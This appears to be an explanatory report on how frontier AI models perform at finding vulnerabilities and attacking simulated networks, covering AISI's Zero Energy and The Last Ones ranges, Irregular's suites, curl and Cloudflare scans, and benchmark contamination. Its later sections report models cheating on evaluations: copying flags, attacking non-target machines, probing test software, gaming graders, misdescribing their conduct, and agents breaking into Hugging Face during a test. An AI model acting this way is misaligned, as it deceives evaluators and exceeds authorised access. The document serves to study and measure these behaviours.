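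Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* calls the model a real step forward for two reasons. The model could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, and it could prove that a suspected flaw was real by writing and running a program to trigger it, revising its theory if nothing happened. Other frontier models had found a fair number of the same bugs in the same setup, but they tended to stop after explaining why a bug was interesting, without establishing whether anyone could exploit it.

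Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that is installed more than twenty billion times. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes a scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code, which somebody with access to the model ran for him. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team spent some hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the team judged the last to be an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all genuine.

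Stenberg concluded that the excitement over the model was mainly marketing, but acknowledged that it might do better on other code. He thinks AI tools in general are far better than older tools at finding security flaws. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

### Code, method and model

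Some of the difference between these accounts must come from differences in the code being searched. Volunteers, companies and automated tools have been searching curl for years, and earlier AI scans had removed many of the easier bugs shortly before Mythos Preview arrived. The scan found no memory errors, although curl is written in C, where they are common. Cloudflare had also tried earlier models on its code, but it was searching dozens of repositories, many of which have presumably had less attention than curl.

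The methods differed at least as much. Cloudflare set up its system to report too much so that it would miss less, then checked the results in several stages. Its staff could also keep adjusting the search. Stenberg received the result of one initial scan, and he supposes that whoever ran it required a high level of certainty. According to the scan's notes, the reviewers checked each candidate by rereading the source. The notes do not mention the step that impressed Cloudflare most, in which the model runs a program to prove its finding. The difference between curl's short list and Cloudflare's long one could therefore partly reflect different thresholds for reporting.

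In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Stenberg says that by November he had received 45 further vulnerability reports on curl from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. More searching evidently found more flaws, so the method used in May partly explains why it found only one. But the confirmed flaws were still minor, as one would expect if curl's long history of testing had already removed the worst. The comparison is imperfect because the later reports may have come from newer models and curl's code had changed in the meantime.

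In a controlled test in November, the security firm Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on three software libraries, keeping the code and method fixed and changing only the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that only one of the 121 potential issues was flagged by all three models, and that 100 came from a single model. On one library, GPT-5.6 Sol found six of the seven issues that passed validation. On another, GLM-5.3 found six validated issues that the other two models missed.

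This seems to contradict the Coordination Centre's view that the model matters less than how people use it. Both could be true if models find similar numbers of flaws but different ones, but in Echo's test Claude Mythos had 25 validated findings and the others had eight or nine each. Echo also ran each model only once. The same model can find different things from run to run, so some of the disagreement between models may come from that variation. Running each model five times would show how much.

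The evidence suggests that the state of the code largely determines how serious the remaining flaws are, while the search method largely determines how many of them are reported and how much work they take to check. The model seems to matter most for combining flaws into a working attack. This is a judgement from a few uncontrolled cases, and a company with neglected code and a good search method could easily see all three effects at once. Still, a scan with one model that finds little is weak evidence of safety.

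### A count of findings is not a chance of compromise

Many findings do not survive checking, and the share that does varies widely with who checks and how.

| Search | Findings put to the check | Outcome | How they were checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl, May 2026 | 5 | 1 vulnerability, low severity | curl's security team |
| curl, to November 2026 | 34 | 19 rejected, 6 of low severity | Stenberg, with AI and other tools |
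| Forescout | 362, including duplicates | 99 vulnerabilities | Software tests and researchers |
| Echo | 55 rated high or critical | 42 passed, possibly with repeats | Automated proofs only |

Even a confirmed flaw may have no effect on an organisation's chance of being breached. It could be in a program that no attacker can reach, or an attacker might need to combine it with three other flaws that the organisation doesn't have. Minor flaws can also be dangerous when combined. In Zawya's *Cloudflare highlights emerging risks and realities of frontier AI models*, Cloudflare points out that Mythos Preview built serious attacks from low-severity bugs that security teams would traditionally overlook. A firm with 200 isolated flaws may be safer than one with five that form a chain, and counting only severe flaws would miss chains made of minor ones.

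Fixing flaws makes the count even harder to interpret, because once the organisation has repaired everything it found, its remaining risk comes from what the search missed. Forescout's work allows a rough estimate of the number missed, because the researchers compared their results with 82 known vulnerabilities. The system found 33 of these, or 40%, as well as 66 new ones. If it caught the same share of unknown flaws as of known ones, there were about 164 unknown flaws in total, and about 98 are still there.

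The true figure is probably higher than 40%, because Forescout's researchers based their scanning rules partly on records of earlier investigations, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of the known flaws. The system was also weaker on errors in a program's logic or design than on memory errors. Any organisation with a record of its past vulnerabilities could make the same check by running the search on old versions of its code and counting how many of the known flaws it finds.

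Flaws found in shared software may go unfixed. In November, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 5,276 distinct, validated vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public register of Glasswing findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Most of the rest had reached the software's maintainers, who must now check and repair them. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it without waiting for anyone else, but it also depends on a lot of other people's code.

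Code review is also limited because it examines what programs are supposed to do, not what is happening on a network. It can include configuration files kept with the code, but it will usually miss the contractor's account that nobody closed, the password that two servers share and the alarm that somebody muted. MeriTalk's *Federal Officials* quotes Nick Polk, a cybersecurity official at the White House budget office: "The first thing you have to do is get into the network." He advised concentrating on strong controls over who can log in, which a review of application code may never examine. Cloudflare argues in *Defend against frontier cyber models* that the architecture around a vulnerability matters more than how quickly it is patched.

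These objections apply more strongly to the Coordination Centre's pilot, and to the Cloudflare and curl scans, than to AISI's exercise. AISI's agents attacked a running system, with its real permissions and monitoring, and reached data they should not have been able to read. This shows that a route existed, but not how likely an attacker was to take it, because AISI did not report how many runs failed, the attack began with a valid login, and AISI describes no security team trying to stop it. A staging copy without real users also lacks the mistakes people make on a working day.

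An organisation can estimate an attack's probability of success by repeating it from the same starting point and counting successes, but a small number of runs leaves the estimate very uncertain. If an agent fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The best answer to the objection is that a security team doesn't need a probability to justify closing a route that an agent has just used. The officer will find it harder to decide how much danger remains after she has closed every route the agent found.

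### Running such a test

AISI's choices offer a reasonable pattern. The organisation should first decide where the attacker starts, what he is after and what counts as success, based on the attacks it fears. A hospital worried about stolen staff passwords might start the agent with a nurse's account and give it the goal of reading records from another ward. If the hospital started the agent with an administrator's account, it would learn little about the risk from a nurse's stolen password.

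The agent then needs a realistic target that it cannot damage or escape from. A staging copy protects real users only if it has no forgotten connection to the live system. It must also match the live system's permissions and monitoring, or the results will not apply to that system. After AI agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet during tests in 2026, the NCSC called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and a plan for the unexpected, and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. A company therefore needs someone who watches the agent while it works and can shut it down at once.

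AISI's experience suggests using more than one method. Code review can check a large amount of code, while a live attack shows which weaknesses an intruder can use. Echo's results also support using more than one model, including cheap ones, since GLM-5.3's three searches cost about $22 and Claude Mythos's about $303. Testers need to record refusals separately from failures. Mythos Preview once declined to look for vulnerabilities in a Cloudflare project, then agreed after a change unrelated to the code, so recording its first response as "no flaws found" would have misled the tester.

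The organisation should use a second model or an automated test to try to disprove each finding before it reaches a senior engineer, as several of the government teams did, so that engineers can spend their time on the findings that remain. The security team compares the agent's record of its actions with the alerts the team received, minute by minute. Any step that raised no alert counts as a finding, even if the attack later failed.

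After the repairs, the testers run the successful attack again from the same starting point. In a chain of five steps, closing any one should be enough to stop that route, so the rerun is an easy way to check whether the repair worked. The agent should also be free to try other routes, because an attacker whose first route is blocked will do the same. AISI plans to repeat its exercise as models improve. Organisations have the same reason to repeat their tests, and a second reason if their systems have changed.

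## The case for unpublished tests shared across models

If AISI repeats its cloud exercise next year and an agent gets further, the reason could be a better model or a change in the platform. Measuring how fast models are improving requires testing each new model on the same unchanged target. Anyone could do this with a published target, but its solutions would eventually end up in training data. AISI and Irregular therefore build targets that they reuse for many models and do not release.

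An evaluator who runs every test can also give each model the same tools, starting point and budget. On ExploitGym, by contrast, each model ran in its own developer's scaffold. A government institute can also obtain models that most organisations can't. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release.

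On a simulated network, an agent can take over every machine without anybody losing data. No company would offer its live network for a dozen complete attacks. Evaluators can also restore a simulation after each test, which keeps the comparison fair by giving every agent the same starting state. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to a target. But a simulation is harmless only while it is sealed off, and agents have broken into Hugging Face while taking a test. AISI kept the internet disconnected throughout its tests on Zero Energy.

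### A trend from secret tasks

An evaluator can use a fixed set of tasks to measure a trend as well as to rank models. AISI has a collection of short hacking tasks, separate from its ranges. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and estimated expert times for the rest. For each model, it then calculates the length of task, in expert time, that the model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

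In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

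These tasks became saturated even though they were kept secret. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, even though AISI had limited the tokens to keep the tasks difficult. Keeping tasks secret can stop models from memorising the answers, but evaluators still need harder tasks as models improve.

### The Last Ones

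AISI's ranges are a harder test. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. Its designers placed weaknesses along a chain, so completing one step gives the agent something it needs for a later step. AISI acknowledges that its early ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents were not penalised for setting off alerts.

| AISI's report | Model | Result on The Last Ones |
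|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | First model to complete it |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Completed it in 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Completed it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly all 32 steps |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covered the model's first checkpoint, a version saved during development. The newer checkpoint was stronger and also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who quotes a score for "Mythos Preview" therefore needs to give the test date as well as the model's name.

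The July results come from The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. "Nearly all" probably refers to an average over runs, since AISI usually plots the average number of steps completed. A model that finishes most of its runs and gets stuck in a few would then average just under 32 steps, so the July models may well have completed the range.

Counting steps gives evaluators a measure of partial progress. A chain of 32 steps also magnifies small differences in reliability even more than a route with five openings does. If the steps were independent, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish the chain about three times in ten, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish about six times in ten. These figures are only approximate because agents can retry a failed step. Still, two models could perform almost identically on short puzzles and differ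 by as much as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did here.

According to The Decoder, a failed run on the ranges does not show whether the model lacked hacking skill or was unable to plan through a long attack. When AISI compares open-weight and closed models, it treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because there are so few ranges.

### Zero Energy

AISI expected its next range, Zero Energy, to last longer. It spent five months building the range with SpecterOps, a US security firm, and the NCSC helped review the security design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

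The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security, which gives the fullest description, says the network has three separate Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing users, computers and permissions. A forest is a self-contained part of it, so an intruder who controls one forest does not automatically control the others. The company also uses single sign-on, reserves a workstation for its administrators, signs or encrypts its internal traffic and runs protective software on its machines.

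An agent starts on a machine with standard hacking tools and a network connection but no login. It must gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest and prove this by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the agents this goal and no further guidance.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) lists the lack of a planted route and stronger security controls among Zero Energy's main differences from The Last Ones. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, based on another outlet's summary, that the NCSC's review had also found no complete route.

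An unplanted route protects strongly against contamination, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had written down. But if every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or there was no way through the network. Evaluators also can't list the steps of an unknown route in advance, so partial progress is harder to score.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run early. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI cautioned it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

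AISI was as surprised by how the Astra models succeeded as by how often they did. The models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services behaved, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges.

Sol's results allow a rough comparison of the two ranges. Sol nearly completed The Last Ones in July but never completed Zero Energy, so the newer range is clearly harder for Sol, though AISI can't quantify the difference. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the results show the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview, but AISI has not reported running Mythos Preview on Zero Energy. So far AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, its hardest range, so it can't yet use that secret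 network to compare models from many companies, as intended.

### Five hours or fifteen

Much of the press gave a shorter time than 15.4 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, for example, says that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. Both figures are correct. The fastest of the 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while 15.4 hours is the median of all 12. The median is the better guide to how long a single attempt typically takes.

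A defender can use the fastest run to estimate how quickly an attacker could succeed if he can afford several attempts at once. An attacker who starts 12 agents together and stops them all when the first one succeeds could expect to wait about five hours and pay around $600, or about $50 per agent. Twelve agents would be easier to notice than one, but nobody was monitoring Zero Energy.

Some coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it. It doesn't show how long skilled human attackers would have needed.

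### What made the range easier or harder

The most important caveat is that the agents could bypass the company's outward-facing machines, which AISI had meant them to break into first. A router configuration error let the agents' machine pass for one already inside the network and connect directly to protected internal services. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this "assumed compromise". According to Diario TI, AISI's own review had missed the error. In the next version, AISI will test agents starting outside and inside the network separately.

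If all three models had the same advantage, as AISI's description implies, the comparison between them is still fair. But because of the error, the perfect score shows only that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this network from a favourable position inside it, not how often it would have reached that position from outside.

Other conditions also helped the models. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly on virtual machines inside other virtual machines. Intruders in Windows networks often rely on stolen logins, so this could matter a good deal, although AISI's results can't show how much. The systems also had no security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that follows the NCSC's advice to patch within hours would be better protected in this respect.

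Nobody investigated the alerts from the protective software either. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a competent team a long time to respond if it noticed the intruder. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, but AISI did not test this.

The models had no internet access or human help, which made the task harder, and AISI thinks a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the results. The size of the network could have raised or lowered the results, because a small network has fewer openings for an intruder to find but also has fewer machines to search and is easier to understand.

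### CyScenarioBench

Irregular has tried to include more of the defenders' side. Its working draft, *CyScenarioBench*, describes scenarios based on real incidents. Irregular first works out what decisions the attackers made and what constrained them, then arranges these in an attack tree, a diagram of the ways to reach a goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new simulated network in which an agent has to make similar decisions.

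Like The Last Ones, Irregular's networks contain weaknesses that an agent can find, but they also have monitoring tools that react to an attacker. Some scenarios include simulated employees, whose wariness of deception depends on their role. In one type of task, the agent has to extract login details from recordings of simulated meetings. Irregular's design addresses a gap that others recognise. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its own tests, and RAND has called for evaluations with active defenders.

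Irregular can test one step, one path through the tree or a whole attack. It also records how an agent failed, for example by choosing a dead end or losing track of what it had already changed on the network. This shows partial progress in more detail than a pass or fail. Irregular admits that its measurement of errors over long attacks is still coarse, and that no simulation fully reproduces the people and defences of a working company.

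In September 2026 Irregular reported results for GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested in cooperation with OpenAI. The model's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten long scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

In Atomic Challenges, a separate suite of 22 short tasks, average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra. But on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. Astra's large advantage over Sol at Zero Energy therefore came in a test where evasion hardly mattered. The suite is small and may measure only some kinds of evasion, but its results are a good reason not to assume that Astra would have the same advantage on a network with a security team.

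### FrontierCyber

CyScenarioBench and AISI's ranges both use invented networks. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite instead has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Each has a goal that Irregular can verify, such as running unauthorised code on a device. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or prepare a route to the goal. Depending on the challenge, the agent may have to discover a new vulnerability or find a way to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

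Real products change constantly, which could make a comparison between models unfair. If one model attacked a program in July and another attacked an updated version in September, the second might do worse only because the program had improved. Irregular therefore tested both models on the same snapshot, a fixed version of the suite.

It also grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, which avoids the circularity of calling a challenge hard because models fail it. Cybench rates its challenges by how long humans took to solve them, but no such time exists for a vulnerability that no human has found. For many of these challenges, a prediction may therefore be the best measure available.

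| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra did far better than Sol overall, but below the Elite band, the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard a challenge will be for a model. Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The overall scores are therefore more trustworthy than a claim that Astra has mastered a particular level.

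The zero for Elite challenges also needs careful interpretation. If the percentages count solved challenges, Sol's results imply that the Elite group contains at most about 30 of the 226 challenges. Some of these might be impossible for any attacker to solve, as might have been true of Zero Energy until someone solved it.

Irregular says that during these tests Astra found and exploited several zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the products' makers did not know about. One could let an attacker with network access run commands on a server through a widely used database program. Another allowed an app on an up-to-date phone to change or delete text messages that it had permission only to read. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the makers and has withheld the details.

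Another strong argument for secrecy, separate from concerns about training data, is that published transcripts can help attackers. Lee and Brumley could publish transcripts of attacks on old flaws in V8, but if Irregular published transcripts of a successful FrontierCyber run before the product's makers had fixed the flaw, it would give attackers a working method. Tests of whether models can find new flaws in current products therefore have to stay at least partly secret for some time, whatever their designers think of openness.

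### What "hardened" covers

GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's "fully hardened targets" but was one of the two models that took over AISI's hardened network. The two evaluators most likely meant different things by "hardened".

AISI uses "hardened" to describe a network of ordinary components that its designers put together according to good practice. They modelled likely threats, limited what administrators could do from ordinary machines, protected internal traffic and had experts review the design. A network could be hardened in this sense without a security team, with some available protections off (AISI had turned off Credential Guard) and with some settings wrong, as the router error shows.

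Irregular does not define "fully hardened". Its targets include individual products such as browsers, databases and phones, so the phrase probably refers to products with all their normal protections on. One successful test supports this reading. Astra ran its own code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox that normally limits the damage such code can do.

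A model could easily fail against a fully protected browser and still take over a well-designed network. The browser's maker may have spent years strengthening a few barriers, and an attacker has to get through all of them. A network offers many routes, and some may depend on how two components that are each secure interact, or on a setting that a reviewer missed. The evaluators may also have allowed different amounts of time and money for the two tests. The median run by GPT-6 Astra at Zero Energy lasted almost two days.

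OpenAI uses the word in a third way. One test for its Critical level of cyber capability is whether a model can create working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Another, according to Thesis9, is whether a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, mainly on this second test. The results are weaker evidence on the first, because Zero Energy is one simulated network with no real critical systems.

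The press has added to the confusion. Mathur calls Zero Energy a "small, weakly defended company network", which is how AISI describes The Last Ones. The word "hardened" means almost nothing on its own, so a security officer who reads that a model did or didn't beat a hardened target should check which protections were on, where the attacker started and whether anyone was responding.

### Nobody's company

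The main weakness of these tests is that they simulate networks no real organisation has. AISI acknowledges that a network with no cloud services is unusual today, and Zero Energy also has none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most companies accumulate. FrontierCyber uses real products, but an organisation's exposure depends on which of them it uses, how it has configured them and what an intruder could reach through them.

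Haigh makes the connection to real networks by noting that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. According to KBY Technologies, he considers the danger greatest for organisations that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a UK certification scheme for basic protections, or the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework. The argument is reasonable where the range and a company differ only in the quality of their controls, but weaker where the company has something the range lacked, such as a team that can disconnect an infected machine within an hour.

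The security officer can apply the same comparison to her own network. Her company is weaker than Zero Energy in one respect if it lets administrators use their everyday laptops for sensitive work, and stronger in two others if it has Credential Guard on and installs updates within a day. She can't combine these differences into a probability, because AISI has not measured how much each protection reduces the models' success. AISI could measure this by running the same model on Zero Energy with one protection changed at a time, which would probably be more useful to defenders than another perfect score on the original network.

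She could also commission a range that resembles her own systems. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps advertises dozens of ready-made networks and offers to build custom ones around a particular technology or attack. A range that copied her network would be a private scenario, and she could not compare its results directly with AISI's. She could run the same models on it, but perhaps not under the same conditions. OpenAI gives only approved security users the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra and monitors what they do with it, whereas AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off.

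## Whether benchmark scores predict results on real systems

Most organisations will never commission a range, so the security officer may have only published scores to go on. She needs to know whether an agent that does well on a benchmark would also do well against a working network. An agent without the skill being tested may have seen, looked up or stumbled on the answer, which can only raise its score. Even when the agent has the skill, the task may leave out much of what a real attack involves, which can make the agent look either better or worse than it would be on a real network.

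### Old puzzles and live contests

To test AI agents on puzzles that had no published solutions yet, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered them in five online hacking contests in 2025 while the contests were still running. They tested each of three models in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and gave every pairing three attempts at each task, with a budget of about $3 an attempt. All the agents competed as one team. A relay program recorded separately what each agent had solved but sent the organisers only the first correct flag for each puzzle, so the agents hardly affected the contests. The same six pairings also attempted 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, whose puzzles date from 2017 to 2023.

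| Model and scaffold | NYU CTF Bench | Live contests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |

On average the agents solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the new ones. The percentages imply that the best pairing solved 17 of 176 live tasks and that three others solved nine each. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far weaker than today's, so the gap between the old and new puzzles is more interesting than the scores themselves.

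Lee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen solutions to the old puzzles in training, but the live puzzles may simply have been harder. To check this, they compared the difficulty weights that CTFtime, a site that tracks hacking contests, gives to each event, and found them broadly similar. But CTFtime weights whole contests, not individual puzzles, and they call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive. The share of human teams that solved each puzzle would measure difficulty more precisely.

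The scaffolds could also explain part of the gap. Several developers of EnIGMA and D-CIPHER also built NYU CTF Bench, so they may have tuned the scaffolds on similar puzzles. Models can also fit a benchmark too closely. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) suspect that a model familiar with how such tasks usually work may score better even on tasks it has never seen.

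### Remembering and looking up

An agent with internet access can look up an answer instead of remembering it. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In 71 cases in their logs, the agent used somebody else's solution. It copied the flag in 63 of them and followed a write-up in the other eight. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contains every flag, and read the answer from it.

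Across the three models, those percentages correspond to 68 and 130 solved tasks out of 540, a rise of 62. The 71 logged cases could therefore account for the whole improvement, although some of the attempts may have failed and the agent might have solved some of the tasks anyway.

The agent's instructions were to begin with a web search, as human contestants often do. Agents without that instruction seem to copy much less. Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They reported in November 2025 that copied answers produced at least 0.3% of the results on Cybench. CAISI found only four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by the older o3, so internet access alone did not double any model's score on Cybench.

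Lee and colleagues measured remembered answers rather than copied ones by adding a line to the ordinary D-CIPHER's prompt, telling it to use no pre-trained knowledge of the task and to rely on its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash combined, the number of solved tasks fell from 49 out of 360 to 35, a relative fall of 29%. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) wrongly describes this as the drop after the removal of 71 memorised cases, which came from the separate web search experiment.

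That 29% is a weak estimate of how much the models had memorised. A prompt can't make a model forget something, so the true effect could be larger. The instruction might also discourage the model from using ordinary security knowledge, in which case the true effect would be smaller. Even if the instruction had made no difference, a gap of 14 tasks would appear by chance roughly one time in ten.

### Where each flag came from

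A more direct approach is to read the record of each run to see how the agent got its answer. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 1,435 attempts at 240 capture-the-flag tasks from four benchmarks, including Cybench. The agents ran on six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2.

The software puts the actions in each run in order and labels each one with its stage of the attack. It then finds where the flag first appeared and checks whether the agent had already carried out a genuine attack on the target. Two AI models judged the runs separately. Security researchers judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with them on 93.5% of the genuine solutions and 86.7% of the cases where no attack took place.

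The agents recovered 1,056 flags. They attacked the target before recovering 72.9% of them, and worked out another 10.9% by reasoning that people then confirmed. The remaining 16.2% were supported by neither an attack nor confirmed reasoning. In 151 of these cases, the agent could read the flag without performing the intended attack, and in only 17 the agent had recalled the answer or looked it up. On one task, all six models read an exposed flag.

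Published answers therefore visibly account for less than 2% of the flags, while carelessly built tasks account for about 14%. The true share for published answers could be higher, because a model that remembers a method from an old write-up and carries it out leaves the same record as one that worked the method out itself. Even so, these counts suggest that a benchmark's builders would probably improve accuracy more by checking where their flags can be read than by looking for memorised ones.

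Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31.0%. The median model recovered the flag in 36% of its Cybench runs, and an observed attack preceded 62% of those recoveries. Counting only those runs, its success rate was about 22%. But faulty tasks also lower agents' scores. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server. It found the organisers' solution in a public code repository and submitted the flag from there. If it had followed the rules, it would have scored zero because the server was unreachable.

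Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered every model's score by between 17% and 23% and changed the order of the models. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. Lee and colleagues had found that their three models kept the same order on old and live puzzles, which gives some support for using a benchmark only to rank models. But the models solved 26, 22 and 18 out of 352 live puzzles, so a few lucky solutions could have changed the order.

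Published answers make some scores on old public suites too high, but the progress of 2026 mostly reflects real skill. The best models saturated AISI's short tasks even though these were unpublished, and no written solution to Zero Energy existed for a model to memorise.

### Forbidden shortcuts on secret tests

Keeping a test secret stops agents from finding its answers online, but they can still look for them in the test itself. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI used an AI monitor to search the records of its cyber tests for such actions, which no prompt had encouraged.

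All five models that AISI checked attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often each model did so over 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks training methods matter more.

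These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. AISI's staff read the records behind every result it publishes, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated one. If every attempt detected in GPT-5.4's runs had succeeded unnoticed, its score would have been at most 14 percentage points too high. The monitor may have missed some attempts, though, so the inflation could have been larger.

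Checking is laborious because the models' own accounts of what they did are unreliable. When AISI asked them about their conduct, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more helpful. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. An organisation that runs a private scenario therefore needs to record the agent's actions with software the agent can't alter.

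Keeping tasks secret also doesn't stop a grader from accepting the wrong result. CAISI used its own version of CVE-Bench, with some unpublished tasks. In several runs, the agent was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it flooded the server with data until the server stopped responding, and the grader gave it full marks. Hamin and Edelman estimate that at least 4.8% of results came from such tricks, many times the share that came from copied answers on Cybench. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and CVE-Bench's developers have since closed several of these loopholes.

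Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the testing environment has to be more secure than the target inside it, because otherwise the easiest way to get a high score is to attack the test. They suggest planting hidden random values, called canaries, in places an honest agent has no reason to look. If a canary appears in an agent's output, the evaluator throws out the score. They also suggest instructing an agent to cheat and giving it a budget of, say, $10,000. If it can't cheat successfully within that budget, and honest agents solve the tasks for less, the scores are more likely to reflect skill.

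AI agents can also attack another organisation's systems to get test material that evaluators hold back, as they did at Hugging Face in July 2026. Accounts differ on what the agents wanted. The Decoder writes that OpenAI's models were looking for a benchmark solution. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

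One incident can't give a success rate, but it does show that the skills these tests measure can work outside a simulation.

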